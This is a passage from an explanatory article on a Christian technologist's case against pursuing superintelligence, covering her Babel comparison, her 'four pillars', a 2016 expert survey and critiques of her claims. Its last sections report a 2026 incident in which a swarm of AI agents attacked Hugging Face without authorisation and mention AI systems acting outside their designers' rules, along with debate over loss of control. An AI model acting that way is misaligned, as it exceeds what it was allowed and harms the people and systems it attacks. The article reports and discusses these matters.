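In July 2023 Ng gave one of five plenary talks at the American Scientific Affiliation's annual meeting, at the University of Toronto's Mississauga campus. Another plenary speaker was Donna Strickland, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to the abstract in the affiliation's *Annual Meeting Agenda* (2023), Ng argued that AI, 5G, connected devices and the decentralised web were merging into a new digital infrastructure, and that people would come to depend on it so heavily that a failure would do more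 harm than a power cut does today.

She wanted its builders to answer seven questions first: is the system truthful, is it just or does it hide bias, does it respect human freedom, is it fair to everyone with a stake in it, is it open to audit, are there checks on its power, and does it benefit people or belittle them and make them afraid? A secular ethicist could accept nearly all of this. The Christian part was mostly in the closing call to action, where Ng urged believers already working in technology to lead the discussion and build the systems themselves. KOE is also meant to prepare them for this.

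In September 2024 she spoke at the Lausanne Movement's fourth congress, in Incheon, South Korea. It was a much larger event than the one in Manila, with 5,200 participants from more than 200 countries, according to Christianity Today's *Fourth Lausanne Congress Embraces Younger Leaders, ‘Marketplace’ Christians, and Technology* (2024). Joann Pittman, who calls herself a "semi-Luddite", heard her there and wrote about the talk in ChinaSource's *Wise Engagement with New Technology*. Pittman took from it that Christians can use AI for support but must never let it replace divine wisdom.

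## Her case against pursuing superintelligence

Ng objects to superintelligence as a goal, and she makes most of her argument in one essay, *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today’s Tower of Babel* (Christianity Today, 2020). She started from the news that spring that Microsoft had built a supercomputer with OpenAI to train very large AI models. Ng took the ultimate aim to be superintelligence.

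Ng argued that superintelligence faces "immense technical limitations" and that people pursuing it underestimate how intricately God designed human beings. She also argued that the people and money devoted to it could instead go into augmented intelligence, which she considers more realistic and more useful.

### The tower and the singleton

Some researchers imagine superintelligence as a "singleton", a single decision-maker so powerful that nothing could threaten it. Ng compares this with the tower in Genesis 11. She writes that both projects seek supremacy, since the builders wanted a tower that reached the heavens and a singleton could dominate people. In her view, both also seek glory for their makers instead of for God, and independence for people who would rather trust what they have made than their Creator. She asks whether superintelligence is "another project of humanity waiting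 to fail".

Ng quotes nobody at OpenAI or Microsoft on why they want superintelligence, so the charge of self-glory is her own inference. The Babel story also fits badly with a prediction of failure. In Genesis, God sees what the builders have begun, says that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them, and stops the work by confusing their language. A reader who applied the story to AI might expect superintelligence to be built unless somebody intervened.

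Many Christians have made the same comparison to Babel, probably independently of Ng. In an interview with Mark Sears, a Christian who builds AI companies, The Gospel Coalition cited the headline of her essay alongside a similar one from the magazine World. Sears thought superintelligence went further than Babel because its makers were trying to create their own God.

### Four pillars

Ng's main opponent in the essay is Stephen Hawking, who predicted that AI would redesign itself faster and faster until humans, held back by slow evolution, could not compete. She says this view presumes evolution, the non-existence of God, and that people are no different from objects. She works from four "biblical pillars" instead:

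- **The image of God.** People bear God's image, which gives them their value and places them below their Creator. She rules out any project that defies this order.
- **The mandate to subdue the earth.** In Genesis 1:28 God puts the earth under human rule. Ng includes AI, so it should submit to people and never supersede them.
- **Spirit, soul and body.** A human being is all three together. AI digitises a fragment of human intelligence, and the spirit, through which people connect with God, is beyond its reach.
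- **Love.** God is love and made people to love, so AI should be a tool for serving them.

Only the claim about spirit, soul and body concerns whether people can build superintelligence. Someone who thought it feasible could accept the rest of her case, which is about whether people should build it. Hawking's prediction doesn't require atheism, since several of the Christian writers discussed below expect superhuman machines or take the prospect seriously.

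### A function of time or of nature

The essay's central question is whether superintelligence is "a function of time", so that enough years of work will produce it, or "a function of nature", and therefore impossible however long people try. To show what experts expected, Ng cited a 2016 survey, whose results she gave as a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2075 and a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2105.

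These figures come from a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which was sent to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. The first figure, 2075, is correct. It was the median year by which respondents saw a 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for an even chance was 2040. Ng's version of human-level AI is a harder target because it includes "self-understanding" and autonomous control.

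The second figure isn't in the survey. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that far better machines would follow within 30 years. The median answer was 75 per cent. Ng, or a source she relied on, seems to have added 30 years to 2075 and dropped the condition. Restoring the condition gives 0.90 × 0.75, or about 68 per cent by 2105. This is a rough minimum, because it combines medians from two questions and human-level AI might arrive well before 2075.

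The slip matters less than how widely the respondents disagreed. Among the field's most-cited researchers the median was 50 per cent, which by the same arithmetic gives about 45 per cent by 2100. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, who sent 72 of the 170 replies, it was 90 per cent. The survey's results conflict on how many respondents share Ng's view. About 18 per cent ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to human-level AI, but only two people said the probability of human-level AI would never reach even 10 per cent.

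The essay leaves the question open, though it is clear which answer Ng prefers. On the Beatrice Institute podcast she gave it: superintelligence is a function of nature. She argued as follows:

1. A human being has a body, a soul and a spirit, and the soul consists of mind, will and emotions.
2. AI researchers have tried to replicate only the mind. Nobody has come near the spirit, which she believes no one can replicate.
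3. Mind and spirit are connected, so people can copy some parts of the mind but never the whole.
4. Human-made intelligence will therefore never be superior to the intelligence God created.

The last step doesn't follow, because a machine can surpass people at something without copying how they do it, as calculators did with arithmetic, and Ng accepts that machines handle more data more accurately than anyone can. Müller and Bostrom use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human "cognitive performance" in virtually all domains. The definition doesn't include having a spirit. If Ng is right about the spirit, a machine could never be a superior human being, but it could still be superintelligent in that sense.

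### Wisdom above intelligence

Ng also argues that surpassing human intelligence would not be enough. She writes that intelligence deals with "what" and shows in efficiency, capacity and accuracy, while wisdom deals with "why" and includes discernment, sound judgment, compassion and intuition. She told Salt&Light that the two are not in the same category, and that pursuing superintelligence insults God, by slighting how he made people, as well as people themselves.

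Ng ranks divine wisdom highest and believes the human spirit receives it from God by revelation. She finds it "far more intriguing" for people to embody God's wisdom than for AI to embody human intelligence.

Her list of what makes up wisdom includes judgment, prudence and compassion. Judgment and prudence show up in decisions, so people can compare how well a machine's decisions turn out with how well a doctor's or a judge's do. But compassion is at least partly a feeling, and a good decision doesn't prove that anyone felt it. Whether AI could be wise is therefore partly an open practical question, which no one can settle in advance with a ranking.

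Ng abbreviates "divine wisdom" to "DW". During the January 2025 symposium, a 75-minute online event with Rosalind Picard, a sign behind Ng read "DW > AI". AI and Faith mistakenly expanded this to "Divine Will" in the headline and text of its report. Ng had spelled out "divine wisdom" in the essay and in her earlier interview with AI and Faith, and Church for Vancouver quotes her as saying "Divine Wisdom" at the event. God's will is what God wants, whereas divine wisdom, as Ng uses the term, is something a person can ask for and use at work, as she believes she did with her patents.

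### Did she change her mind about emotions?

According to Church for Vancouver's report on the symposium, Ng said that AI can replicate the human mind, will and emotions, and so the soul, but has neither a spirit nor a human body. This is hard to reconcile with her 2020 claim, repeated on the podcast, that AI was "unable to elicit emotions", though it could simulate sadness in very limited ways. By "elicit" she seems to mean "feel", because a film or a chatbot can obviously make its audience sad, and her example is the sadness that compassion produces in someone who sees a starving child.

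The sentence about replicating emotions is the reporter's paraphrase and doesn't appear in AI and Faith's report or in Calvin University's abstract of the recording, *About AI & Christianity* (Ng, Picard and Schuurman, 2025). According to the abstract, she thinks AI does only "probabilistic pattern matching" and simulates reasoning without understanding or purpose. She probably meant that AI simulates emotions too, as she had said in 2020. If she instead meant that AI can reproduce the whole soul, she had abandoned her podcast claim that people can copy only parts of the mind, and her case would rest on the spirit and the body alone.

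Ng also told the symposium that AI will not be an idol because it can never have access to divine wisdom, according to Church for Vancouver. But people can worship something inferior to themselves, as the Israelites did with the golden calf, which had no wisdom either.

### The claims that evidence can test

Ng told the Beatrice Institute that AI finds correlations but not causes, and that it cannot answer "why" or think from first principles. In 2025 she added that it only gives the impression of reasoning.

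Her best example comes from a project with the University of Maryland on the health records of a couple of million veterans. About 95 per cent of them had high blood pressure, so a reading of 165 was normal in the data. Ng concludes that AI has no access to a truth independent of its data. The example shows the danger of training a system on one unusual group. But the healthy limit of 130 that she treats as the independent truth also came from data. Doctors set it by studying what happened to patients, and the main American guideline used 140 until 2017. A general model also has medical literature in its training data, so it can supply the limit when the records don't.

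By late 2026 the claim about reasoning was very hard to defend. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Each step in a proof has to follow from earlier ones, and a computer checked that these did. Someone can still say that the agents understood nothing, but that is a claim about inner experience rather than about what AI can do.

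Credit for the idea is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, a person supplied what Ng calls the "light bulb", and her advice to use AI as a companion to human insight looks stronger. Even then, the agents would still have had to reason their way to a complete proof.

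Ordinary software work tests her claim about causes in a small way, which a mathematical proof doesn't. A coding agent that changes one line, reruns the program and checks whether the fault is gone is doing a causal experiment, and companies now use such agents every day.

AI's remaining weaknesses are mostly different from the ones Ng named. In *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right repeatedly and on close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. These results support Ng's advice to take AI "with a grain of salt", but give no sign of a fixed limit on what AI can do.

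None of these results bears on whether AI has a spirit. Ng bases her belief that it has none on scripture, so she would have no reason to drop that belief if a model scored 100 per cent, and she can't use it to predict the score.

### What the money could do instead

In her interview with AI and Faith, Ng said that if people stopped chasing superintelligence, AI could raise manufacturing productivity, make governments more efficient and remake healthcare, much as electricity changed daily life. She expected countries that took this approach, such as China, to gain a competitive edge. In the same answer, she criticised China for using face recognition to control its people.

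Researchers and chips are scarce, so the two kinds of work compete. But the general models that labs build in pursuit of greater capability can also serve as the tools she wants. OpenAI's products already do the kind of web tasks that she designed a separate system for at IBM. Google's Gemini tutor is another example. In a randomised trial by Google DeepMind, described in June 2026 in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, eight weeks of teacher-led work with the tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils typically gain in a year.

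This is augmentation in Ng's sense, since teachers stayed in charge, and it came from a lab that leads in AI capability. But Google was testing its own product. The stronger students also gained most, which should trouble Ng because she counts barriers to equity among AI's risks. A capable model doesn't guarantee such gains either. Liu and colleagues found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026) that access to an AI tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

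The opportunity cost is therefore smaller than Ng suggests but probably not zero. Better models reach ordinary users, but somebody still has to work out how to make them useful. Picard's career supports Ng on this point. Picard co-founded the company behind the first seizure-detecting smartwatch cleared by US regulators, according to the American Scientific Affiliation, and developing the watch did not require a superintelligence programme.

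### The risk missing from her list

When AI and Faith asked Ng where she saw risk, she named barriers to equity, hidden bias, state surveillance, misinformation that could sway elections, and people handing their decisions to a machine "far inferior to human wisdom". These are all harms that people cause with AI or let it cause. She did not mention the possibility that developers might lose control of a system more capable than they are.

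The survey Ng cites in her essay could have suggested a larger danger. Müller and Bostrom also asked about the long-run impact of human-level AI. Respondents put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 18 per cent on average, and the most-cited authors put it at 8 per cent.

Other Christian writers focus on control. William Jones (2025), in *God, Humanity and AI*, writes that superhuman autonomous systems would be "by nature, uncontrollable". He quotes a May 2025 letter to President Trump from evangelical leaders who were keen on AI for medicine and other everyday uses, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Ng advocates almost exactly the same programme, but for nearly the opposite reason, since she appeals to nature to argue that nobody can build such machines.

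The question became more urgent in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for a slowdown. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* found Christian scientists and thinkers divided. The biophysicist David Watts came closest to Ng's view. He called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on materialism, but he did not rule it out. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of extinction "overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems.

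Christians also disagree about whether to believe AI companies' warnings. Picard told the 2025 symposium that AI executives mislead people to create fear and raise the value of their firms, according to Church for Vancouver. Russell Moore (2026), writing in the magazine that had published Ng's essay, takes the executives' warnings about control more seriously in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*. Picard and Moore could both be right, because an executive can profit from a true warning. Gina Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two Catholic AI specialists think the calls for a slowdown are worth heeding.

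People who share Ng's view of what AI is can still worry about control. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel holds that AI cannot become conscious as humans are, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026). He also links reports of AI systems acting outside their designers' rules to the Bible's account of human disobedience. Sears, in his interview with The Gospel Coalition, was less worried about catastrophe than about companion chatbots slowly eroding relationships. His concern is closer to Ng's 2025 warning that AI can steal young people's attention from their calling.

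Ng would probably reply that none of this shows machines surpassing people. She told Salt&Light there was "no doubt" that machines are more capable at many things, but she ranked wisdom far above them. She might well treat the Hugging Face attack as a failure to govern AI, since her second pillar requires people to keep it in submission. In 2025 she advised Christian leaders to choose faith over fear and take up that duty. "If the church is afraid of AI, who will guard the truth?" she asked, as Church for Vancouver reports.

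That reply would not satisfy Jones, who doubts that anyone could govern such systems. Ng told AI and Faith that whether a technology is a blessing or a curse depends on "whose hands it ends up in", but nobody had authorised the agents to attack Hugging Face. A system with enough skill can get out of control even if it has no spirit or wisdom. Ng could accept this and keep all four of her pillars. It would give her a stronger reason to oppose superintelligence than the opportunity cost, because losing control is much worse than wasting effort.
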